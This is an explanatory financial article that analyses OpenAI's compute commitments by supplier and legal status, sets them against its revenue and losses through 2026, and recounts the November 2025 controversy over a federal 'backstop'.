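# OpenAI's $1.4 trillion compute commitments, its revenue and the "backstop" controversy

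## What is in the $1.4 trillion, and how much of it is binding?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware allowed it to adopt a new corporate structure that makes it easier to raise capital and turn a profit. Training AI models and running them for hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of computing power ("compute"), which comes from data centers full of specialized chips. OpenAI rents most of this capacity from cloud providers, which sell access to machines in their data centers. Microsoft, a major shareholder, was its exclusive cloud provider until early 2025, according to Fortune's (2025) report on OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

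OpenAI rents mostly for financial reasons. A single large campus can cost more to build and equip than OpenAI earns in a year. Renting spreads that cost over time and leaves much of the upfront spending to the supplier. No single supplier was likely to fund everything OpenAI wanted. Its ambitions went far beyond the investment Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025).

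The plans became famous because they were more than a hundred times OpenAI's reported annual revenue. On a podcast released on 31 October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that," according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). A person familiar with the matter later told Reuters that revenue for 2025 was $13 billion, in a report The Manila Times published as *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026).

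A compute commitment is a promise, of varying legal force, to buy or rent computing capacity over several years. The industry sizes large data centers in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electric power that serves as a rough measure of their computing capacity; New York City uses 10 GW in summer (Fortune, 2025). A letter of intent states planned terms but usually does not bind either side to the deal. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 above $20 billion on this measure. Cash burn is negative free cash flow, the amount by which a company's spending on operations and investment exceeds the cash it receives.

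### From gigawatts to dollars

Altman first stated the total publicly on a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its restructuring. He said OpenAI was committed to developing 30 GW of computing resources for $1.4 trillion (Seetharaman, 2025, *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*). In a post on 6 November, he said the commitments covered "the next 8 years".

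Smaller totals had circulated for weeks, and they all follow from OpenAI executives' estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs around $50 billion. The Financial Times reported that estimate, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* repeated it. In September the plan stood at 17 GW, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025), whose headline figure of $850 billion is 17 times $50 billion. By early October the Financial Times put the deals at more than 20 GW, and 20 times $50 billion is the $1 trillion in that month's headlines. Altman's 30 GW for $1.4 trillion works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt, in line with the capital cost of "more than $40 billion" that Seetharaman gives.

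So the $1.4 trillion looks much more like a capacity target multiplied by a price than a sum of contract values, and that price could change. If the cost of a gigawatt fell by $5 billion, the total for 30 GW would fall by $150 billion without any cancellations. Altman hoped for a much larger fall, to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the five-year life of the equipment, according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*, but he was talking about future construction to which OpenAI had not yet committed.

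Longport reported that the $1.4 trillion included the deals already announced with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle. It is unclear whether it also included the Microsoft contract, which became public on the day of the livestream. Altman was still using the same round number after the Amazon agreement, which came six days after the livestream.

### What OpenAI signed in 2025

The contracts for rented capacity are valued in dollars, and the largest is with Oracle, the database and cloud company. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, and in September OpenAI (2025) put the value at more than $300 billion over five years. At full capacity that is roughly $67 billion per gigawatt, well above the $50 billion rule of thumb, presumably because rent has to cover power, staff, interest and Oracle's profit as well as construction.

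The commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is worded more firmly. According to the joint announcement that OpenAI (2025) published in October, OpenAI "has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". "Incremental" means on top of earlier promises. Microsoft (2025) had already mentioned a "new, large Azure commitment" in January, so OpenAI's full obligation to Microsoft may well be bigger than the widely quoted $250 billion.

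The Amazon agreement is for $38 billion, with "continued growth" over seven years, according to OpenAI (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) treated that sum as a minimum. Earlier that year, OpenAI signed a five-year, $12 billion contract with CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has a bold plan to pay for its $1 trillion spending*. OpenAI can cancel part of its commitments to CoreWeave, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, a small publication that tracks such contracts.

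The agreements with chip companies were announced in gigawatts, with no purchase price. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent covering at least 10 GW, with details to follow "in the coming weeks", according to OpenAI (2025). Nvidia's figure of up to $100 billion was money it might invest in OpenAI, not money OpenAI promised to pay. Broadcom is to build 10 GW of chips and networking equipment to OpenAI's designs, with deployment running to the end of 2029, according to OpenAI (2025). The two companies signed a term sheet, Verdict reported. A term sheet outlines a deal and is not ordinarily the deal itself.

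The most exact of these documents is AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed American companies must file with the securities regulator after a major event. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, described a plan for 6 GW, but OpenAI made a binding commitment to purchase only the first gigawatt. Its incentive to buy the other five is the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each, which it earns in steps as its purchases grow and if AMD's share price meets certain targets. An incentive that large may work very well, but it does not oblige OpenAI to buy the chips.

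| Supplier | Announced | Size | Term | Legal status when announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025; value in September | Over $300bn; up to 4.5 GW | 5 years | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed | OpenAI, AIStockWire |
| Microsoft | 28 October 2025 | $250bn beyond earlier commitments | Undisclosed | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed | OpenAI, AIStockWire |
| Amazon | 3 November 2025 | $38bn | 7 years | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed | OpenAI, AIStockWire |
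| CoreWeave | Earlier in 2025 | $12bn (first contract only) | 5 years | Signed; partly cancelable | ITPro, AIStockWire |
| Nvidia | 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW | From late 2026; no end date | Letter of intent | OpenAI |
| AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | Share rights expire October 2030 | Binding for the first 1 GW | AMD |
| Broadcom | 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Term sheet | OpenAI, Verdict |

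All dollar values for the chip deals are outside estimates, and they vary widely. For Broadcom, the venture investor Tunguz assumed $35 billion per gigawatt and got $350 billion. The rule of $50 billion per gigawatt would give $500 billion, though it covers a whole data center, not just Broadcom's share. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025), people familiar with OpenAI's plans spoke of "tens of billions of dollars". ITPro put the AMD deal at up to $100 billion. Tunguz's total for all suppliers, $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035, is based partly on guesses like these.

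### The same gigawatt, twice

Adding up the rows of the table would also count some capacity more than once. A working gigawatt needs a building with a power supply and chips, and OpenAI often announced these separately. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that OpenAI was buying Nvidia chips through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). OpenAI's $38 billion deal with Amazon also includes access to Nvidia chips. AMD counts purchases by third parties toward OpenAI's 6 GW, so if Oracle, for example, installed AMD chips for OpenAI's use, the same machines could appear in both AMD's gigawatts and Oracle's dollars. OpenAI plans to put Broadcom's racks in its partners' data centers as well as its own.

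Outsiders cannot tell how large the overlap is. Kress said that OpenAI wanted to buy from Nvidia directly in future, so the planned 10 GW was not simply chips already on order through cloud providers. But chips that OpenAI buys directly still need a data center, and Oracle or another partner may supply it. The three chip deals total 26 GW, and Oracle's 4.5 GW brings the sum to 30.5 GW, very near Altman's 30 GW. This may be a coincidence, but if OpenAI did reach its total that way, the $1.4 trillion probably includes some double counting.

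### What OpenAI would actually owe

Signed contracts with a dollar value differ in how firmly they bind the buyer. The most important term is whether the buyer must pay regardless of use. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had to publish such terms before selling shares to the public, so its filings are a useful comparison. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic can still leave those deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can drop certain blocks of capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

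Nobody outside the parties can do this exercise for OpenAI, because the company had made no public filing of its own by mid-November 2026 and its suppliers disclose little. AIStockWire's ledger lists $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach. For $688 billion of that, the public documents do not settle whether OpenAI can cancel. That figure equals the combined total for Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion, after an expansion in 2026). The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras, is partly cancelable. Unclear public documents are not evidence that OpenAI can cancel easily, as AIStockWire also points out, but they do mean that nobody can responsibly call the whole sum either binding or optional.

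Based on the ledger, OpenAI's binding commitments in late 2025 came to at most roughly $630 billion, or 45 percent of $1.4 trillion, plus the value of AMD's one binding gigawatt. This excludes the $100 billion that Amazon and OpenAI added in 2026. The rest of Altman's total consisted of plans, preliminary agreements and later phases that OpenAI could decline. The Financial Times reached a similar view in October 2025. According to ITPro's summary of its count, many of the plans were tiered so that OpenAI could scale them back or drop them.

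Who develops a site also affects what OpenAI owes and when. Oracle was to finance the three new sites it was developing for Stargate, according to a New York Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). In an arrangement like that, the supplier pays for construction and OpenAI pays rent, normally only once capacity is available. If OpenAI develops a site itself, it or whoever finances the site must pay for construction, and those costs come early. In July 2026, OpenAI announced the first data center for which it is lead developer and designer, as Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reported. OpenAI has committed $20 billion to the site, which is in Georgia, and contracted for 3.2 GW of power between 2028 and 2032, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026).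 That is only about $6 billion per gigawatt, so the $20 billion can hardly include the chips for the full site. A reported figure for a data center may cover the building, the building and its equipment, or several years of rent.

### How the contracts have changed

The Nvidia letter of intent fared worst. In November 2025 Nvidia warned shareholders in its quarterly filing that "there is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" (CNBC, reproduced in Newsio, 2025). In December Kress confirmed that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling reporters that the $100 billion investment "was never a commitment". A $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares replaced it, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment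 Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The Broadcom plan also sounded tentative. VectorShift's summary of Broadcom's results for the last quarter of fiscal 2025 describes the 10 GW as an "alignment" for 2027 to 2029.

The cloud contracts stayed in place or grew. On 27 February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI expanded their agreement by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (OpenAI, 2026). In April Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership so that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft (2026) did not mention the $250 billion in its post about the change, and AIStockWire still counted it in November. Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that it had all the funding needed to fulfill its contract. It also said that the Abilene campus was nearly complete and that the first racks of new Nvidia chips at the next campus, in Shackelford County,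 Texas, were weeks from being handed over, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded and pre-empts media reports* (2026). Shackelford is one of the sites meant to supply the 4.5 GW, so most of that capacity, and probably most of the rent, was still to come.

### $600 billion, then $750 billion

In February 2026 a new total appeared. OpenAI was now targeting roughly $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, the person who spoke to Reuters said. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the projection had risen to around $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers, in a passage that OODA Loop (2026) quotes. (An investor presentation from the same month has $856 billion, for a category that may be wider.)

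The $1.4 trillion and the newer $600 billion total cover different periods, so the $800 billion gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI dropped that much in promises. The first covers eight years, from late 2025 to late 2033, while the second stops at the end of 2030. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, which would leave more than $500 billion for the years after 2030. Payments will not be even, since suppliers must build the data centers first. Tunguz's assumed schedule for the $300 billion Oracle contract starts with $25 billion in 2027, runs at $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2031 and ends with $35 billion in 2032. On that schedule, a total that stops at the end of 2030 would leave out $95 billion even though the contract had not changed.

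The figures also cover different items. Altman's figure appears to count roughly the full capital cost of 30 GW of capacity, including equipment that partners would buy and own. The $600 billion and $750 billion figures are projections of OpenAI's own spending on compute, so they would include only a year or two of rent for a data center that opens in 2029. Projections can also include capacity that OpenAI has not yet contracted for and omit options that it expects to let lapse.

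None of this shows that the ambition stayed the same. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI itself presented the February figure as a moderation. By then, Nvidia's 10 GW had gone five months without a definitive agreement. Some of the difference between $1.4 trillion and $600 billion is probably a real retreat, but the published numbers are not good enough to say how much. The increase from $600 billion to $750 billion is easier to interpret, because both projections run through 2030 and the Journal reported the second as a revision of the first. Amazon's extra $100 billion, which OpenAI announced a week after the $600 billion became public, may account for part of that increase.

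## How does OpenAI's revenue compare with what it has promised to spend?

When Brad Gerstner raised the mismatch on the BG2 podcast, Sam Altman disputed the $13 billion revenue figure and then defended the $1.4 trillion in commitments. He said OpenAI was taking "a forward bet" that revenue would keep rising steeply, according to Ma. Besides ChatGPT, he was counting on a cloud business, a consumer device and AI that automates science. He conceded that OpenAI might have too little computing power, which could leave revenue short of forecasts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the same episode that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen.

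Gerstner's number was right. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to accounts obtained by the independent journalist Ed Zitron and summarized in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Altman's "well more" fits only the annual rate of sales late in the year. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that revenue grew 35.7 percent from the previous quarter to about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That implies revenue of about $4.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $17 billion.

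### Revenue, costs and losses

Revenue in 2025 was three and a half times the $3.7 billion of 2024, but costs far exceeded revenue in both years. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, presumably mostly to rent computers for training. Cost of revenue, probably mainly the expense of running models for users, was $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, five times the 2024 figure. Total costs in 2025 were about $34 billion, and *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure.

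The most useful measure of OpenAI's losses is its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, which was almost $21 billion in 2025. The net loss was nearly $39 billion, but much of that was a one-time accounting adjustment connected with the change of corporate structure. TechSpot prefers a figure of about $8 billion, which excludes the adjustment, but this is hard to accept as a measure of the underlying business because it is far smaller than the operating loss.

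In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The 2025 figures make this doubtful. OpenAI had about $5.6 billion left after cost of revenue, a gross margin of roughly 42 percent. It spent slightly more than that $5.6 billion on sales and marketing, so it would have lost money that year even if it had spent nothing on research. The gross margin fell to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 张 reports.

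The quarterly figures for 2026 come from leaks about what OpenAI told its investors. *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, covers the first half of the year and notes that the second-quarter loss includes employees' stock pay. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the loss. Operating costs in the table are revenue plus the operating loss.

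| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs | Costs per $1 of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | $8.8bn | $12.5bn | $3.37 | TechSpot |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $20.9bn | $34.0bn | $2.60 | TechSpot |
| Q1 2026 | $5.7bn | $9.3bn | $15.0bn | $2.63 | CBINEWS |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7bn | $12.3bn | $19.0bn | $2.84 | CBINEWS |
| Q3 2026 | $10bn | $13.5bn | $23.5bn | $2.35 | The Straits Times, Landymore |

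OpenAI's revenue grew about 18 percent in the second quarter, while its costs grew about 27 percent. In the third quarter, revenue grew nearly 50 percent and costs about 24 percent, but the loss still widened because costs started from a much higher base. Over the first three quarters, OpenAI had $22.4 billion in revenue and lost $35.1 billion.

### $70 billion or $50 billion?

The table shows only revenue earned over a stated period. The larger numbers in headlines are usually annualized revenue, which companies have no standard way to calculate. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Landymore describes the method as combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of customers' usage, which would make part of the number a forecast.

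In the autumn of 2026, news outlets reported two very different revenue run rates for OpenAI for the same month. On 29 September, Axios reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day, with Oracle losing 5.5 percent and CoreWeave 8 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

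The difference was mainly due to accounting. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, it arose from an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon as revenue, and pays those companies a share that averages about 16 percent. OpenAI normally leaves such sales out. Wheatley puts the higher figure at $68 billion and also reports that it included partners' gross revenue, while the $50 billion was net.

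A 16 percent commission could not explain the whole gap, because subtracting 16 percent from $70 billion leaves about $59 billion. If the accounting explanation is right, the higher figure must have included partner sales that OpenAI does not count, or from which it receives a much smaller share than Anthropic does.

Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion fits a run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. At $50 billion, September revenue would be about $4.2 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month. That is consistent with growth from the second-quarter average of $2.2 billion a month. At $70 billion, September revenue would be $5.8 billion, leaving only $2.1 billion for each of the two months before. Revenue would have had to fall below the second-quarter average over the summer, when OpenAI was telling investors that growth had picked up. The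 $50 billion run rate is therefore the one to compare with OpenAI's reported revenue and its bills.

### The stall in October and November

OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. So revenue was about the same as two months earlier and had not dropped from $70 billion during the autumn. It was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations.

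The shortfall looks real. If $50 billion was 20 percent under plan, the plan for the end of November was about $62.5 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would put the run rate at almost exactly $62.5 billion at the end of November, so the year-end target was probably on the narrower, net basis. OpenAI would have to increase its run rate by 40 percent in December alone to reach that target.

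The Journal's sources blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and on customers who were not increasing their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity, where it sells products under its Daybreak program. It also said that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. These statements are compatible with the Journal's report, because the enterprise figure covers the quarter before the stall and OpenAI gave no amounts for advertising or cybersecurity.

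Two months of flat revenue have little effect on the 2026 total. If December revenue is also at an annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $35 billion for the full year. The effect on later years could be much larger, because OpenAI's spending plans assume rapid growth from a higher starting point.

### Does the popular comparison hold?

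At $13 billion a year, OpenAI would need all of its revenue for about 108 years to pay for its $1.4 trillion in plans. Nobody expected revenue to stay flat, and by the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was earning at three times the 2025 rate. The 108-year figure is therefore worthless as a forecast, but it shows how much growth the plans relied on.

Spreading the $1.4 trillion evenly, at $175 billion a year, gives a fairer comparison. That is about 13 times revenue in 2025 and five times the likely revenue for 2026. 张 puts OpenAI's non-cancelable compute purchases at about $665 billion through 2030, a figure closer to a legal obligation, but OpenAI has published no contract terms that would confirm it. Those purchases would average $133 billion a year over the five years from 2026, nearly four times the likely revenue for 2026.

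OpenAI's computing bills start low and grow as data centers open. Smith reports that OpenAI's forecasts from the summer of 2025 showed a loss of $9 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, mainly because of computing costs. OpenAI made those forecasts before it signed its most recent computing deals.

The cash figures for 2026 confirm that OpenAI's payments are smaller in the early years. The Information reported in December that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. Added to revenue of about $35 billion, that suggests OpenAI will spend roughly $80 billion in cash on everything, including salaries and marketing, which is less than half of $175 billion. The smaller early payments give revenue time to grow, but they also push the largest payments into years for which there are only forecasts.

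### The July 2026 presentation

The most detailed of these forecasts comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. The Financial Times reported its contents in September, and Stan compared them with earlier projections.

| Item | July 2026 presentation | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | About $36bn | |
| Revenue in 2030 | $350bn | About $200bn (summer 2025) |
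| Compute and infrastructure through 2030 | About $856bn | About $600bn (February 2026, compute only) |
| Cash burn, 2026–2030 | $278bn | About $305bn (May 2026) |

Planned spending rose while expected cash burn fell. Stan's explanation is that partners finance much of the build, so their spending does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow. Higher expected revenue could also reduce the expected burn. The comparison also uses figures from different months, February for the $600 billion and May for the $305 billion.

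To go from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year. It has grown much faster so far, by about 250 percent in 2025 and, based on the presentation's figure, about 175 percent in 2026. An annual rate of 77 percent is about 15 percent a quarter, less than the 18 percent growth that disappointed investors in the second quarter of 2026. But sustaining that rate for 16 quarters in a row would be hard because the base keeps getting larger.

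At 50 percent a year, which would still be exceptional for a company of this size, revenue in 2030 would be about $182 billion, not much more than half the projection. The damage would add up along the way:

| Revenue | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 77% a year | $36bn | $64bn | $112bn | $198bn | $350bn | $760bn |
| Growth of 50% a year | $36bn | $54bn | $81bn | $122bn | $182bn | $475bn |

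The presentation's figures for 2027 to 2029 may differ from the smooth path in the first row. On that path, five years of revenue plus $278 billion of cash burn would cover about $1.04 trillion of spending, enough for the $856 billion and some $180 billion of other costs. The slower path brings in $285 billion less revenue. If spending did not change, the burn would roughly double, to more than $560 billion. In practice, some costs would fall because OpenAI would need less capacity to serve fewer customers.

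It is not obvious where $350 billion a year would come from. Consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT brought in about 60 percent of revenue in early 2026, according to 张, and the main plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023. Only about 50 million of more than 900 million weekly users were paying in mid-2026. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need almost 1.5 billion subscribers to bring in $350 billion a year. Much of the growth would therefore have to come from businesses, advertising or products that barely exist yet. OpenAI faces strong competition in business sales, and it cut the prices of two of its models in the summer of 2026.

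### How good were OpenAI's earlier forecasts?

OpenAI's record on revenue is good. It took in $13 billion in 2025 against an internal target of $10 billion, and by that summer it was already forecasting $13 billion. Its long-range projections have also risen. In 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was predicting revenue of $100 billion by 2029. The summer 2025 documents put the operating loss for 2028 at about three-quarters of that year's revenue, which implies revenue of about $100 billion in 2028, a year sooner. On the podcast, Gerstner suggested OpenAI would reach $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, and Altman cut in with "How about '27?" That now looks optimistic, since revenue would have to nearly triple in 2027, and even the 77 percent path reaches only $64 billion that year.

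The cost forecasts have been much less accurate. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion that year, and it spent $34 billion. Some of the difference may be accounting, if the forecast left out stock pay, but that is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 50 percent. In the same documents, OpenAI projected that cash burn would be 57 percent of revenue in 2026. Burn is now $45 billion on revenue of about $35 billion, or about 130 percent.

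OpenAI's longer-term projections of cash burn have also risen. In 2025 it expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, according to The Information. The July presentation projects $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, more than twice as much over a period of the same length. The $45 billion for 2026 was higher than OpenAI had expected, so the July total may already be out of date. If it still holds, OpenAI would burn $233 billion from 2027 through 2030, an average of $58 billion a year.

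## What did OpenAI say about a federal backstop, and what did the government do?

Much of the money for OpenAI's data centers is borrowed, so interest rates greatly affect their cost. At the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California on Wednesday 5 November 2025, OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar brought up the government while discussing how to finance chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) covered the onstage interview the same day. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) wrongly dates the remark to Monday.

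### What Friar said

The interviewer, the Journal's Sarah Krouse, asked about OpenAI's spending. Friar said the company's main goal was to keep its technological lead, which meant getting the latest chips before its competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. To pay for them, OpenAI was "looking for an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even" government, according to a transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025).

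Krouse asked Friar whether she meant a federal subsidy. Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said the guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company take on more debt on top of its own money. When Krouse asked if this was a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly."

Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was talking to the White House about formalizing such a backstop. Friar said the White House often asked for OpenAI's expert view of the sector. When pressed on whether anything tangible was being planned, she said there was nothing to announce and nothing going on at the time.

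Friar introduced both "backstop" and "guarantee" herself and correctly explained what a guarantee does for a borrower, so it is hard to see her remarks as one badly chosen word. But she was describing support that OpenAI would find useful, and she did not say the company had applied for it.

### How a loan guarantee works

A loan guarantee is a third party's promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not. "Backstop" is a broader term for any arrangement in which a third party agrees to cover losses or payments that the main party cannot.

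Suppose a company buys $50 billion of AI chips with $15 billion of its own money and $35 billion of debt. Lenders want 9 percent interest, or $3.15 billion a year, because the company loses money and the chips may be worth little in a few years. If the federal government guarantees the debt, the lenders no longer have to worry much about the company or its chips, so they accept 5 percent, or $1.75 billion a year. The guarantee saves the company $1.4 billion a year for as long as it owes the full amount.

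The other benefit Friar mentioned is a higher "loan to value", the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow. In the example, a guarantee might lead lenders to raise it from 70 to 90 percent, so the company could borrow $45 billion and put in only $5 billion. It would still pay less interest than before, and its original $15 billion would cover three purchases of this size instead of one.

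The guarantee moves the risk of default from the lenders to the taxpayer, without making the chips last longer or the customers pay more. If the company in the first example stopped paying when it still owed $28 billion, and the chips sold for $12 billion, the government would cover the remaining $16 billion, which is more than eleven years' worth of the interest saving. A government can charge a fee for taking this risk, but a fee that covered it in full would use up much of the saving.

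### Three days of replies

Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that Friar retracted the remark on LinkedIn late that Wednesday. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which needs both the private sector and the government to play their part. Tom's Hardware was unconvinced because that point had been only a minor part of her answer onstage.

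On Thursday David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place (Newsio, *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’*, 2025). He added that the government did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

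Sam Altman's much longer post followed later on Thursday. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) goes through it in detail. It dealt with five subjects:

- **Guarantees for data centers.** Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that governments should not pick winners or losers.
- **Government-owned capacity.** Governments could build and own AI infrastructure, perhaps with low-cost capital, but "the upside of that should flow to the government as well", in words that SpaceDaily quotes. They could also agree to buy large amounts of computing power and decide how to use it.
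- **Chip factories.** OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government as part of a wider effort to get chip plants built in the United States. It had not formally applied for any financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).
- **Paying for the build.** As on the podcast, Altman was relying on fast revenue growth. He wrote that OpenAI might also raise more equity or debt.
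- **Rescue.** "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, and other companies would carry on serving customers. He saw a role for government as insurer of last resort only in catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI.

Altman's explanation about chip factories does not fit Friar's answer very well. AFP reports that she was talking about AI data centers and their uncertain lifespan, and her retraction referred to OpenAI's "infrastructure commitments". His explanation may well accurately describe what OpenAI had discussed in Washington, though.

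The proposal for government-owned capacity also allows more public support than it seems to. If a government signed a long contract to buy computing power from a private data center, the owner could use the contract to borrow more cheaply. Unlike in a bailout, the government would get computing power for its money, but it would still take on some of the risk that demand falls short. Altman's condition about the upside would rule out the most one-sided deals of this kind.

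On Friday 7 November, Trump administration officials said they were not considering a financial backstop for AI companies and had no plans to. The officials spoke anonymously, according to Wingrove's *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar*, so their statement was weaker than a formal policy. Wingrove also noted that Trump had already departed from conservative orthodoxy by taking a federal stake in the struggling chip maker Intel.

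Sacks and Altman both assumed that if one company failed, its rivals would stay healthy. Governments usually face more pressure to step in when many borrowers get into trouble together, a possibility neither post addressed.

### What OpenAI had asked for in writing

Nine days before the conference, OpenAI had sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy an 11-page letter on AI policy. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for several kinds of public money, mostly for other companies.

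The request closest to OpenAI's own business concerned the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for companies that build semiconductor plants in the United States. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to the chip supply chain, electrical grid components, the production of AI servers and "AI data centers". He wrote that this would lower the cost of capital and "de-risk early investment".

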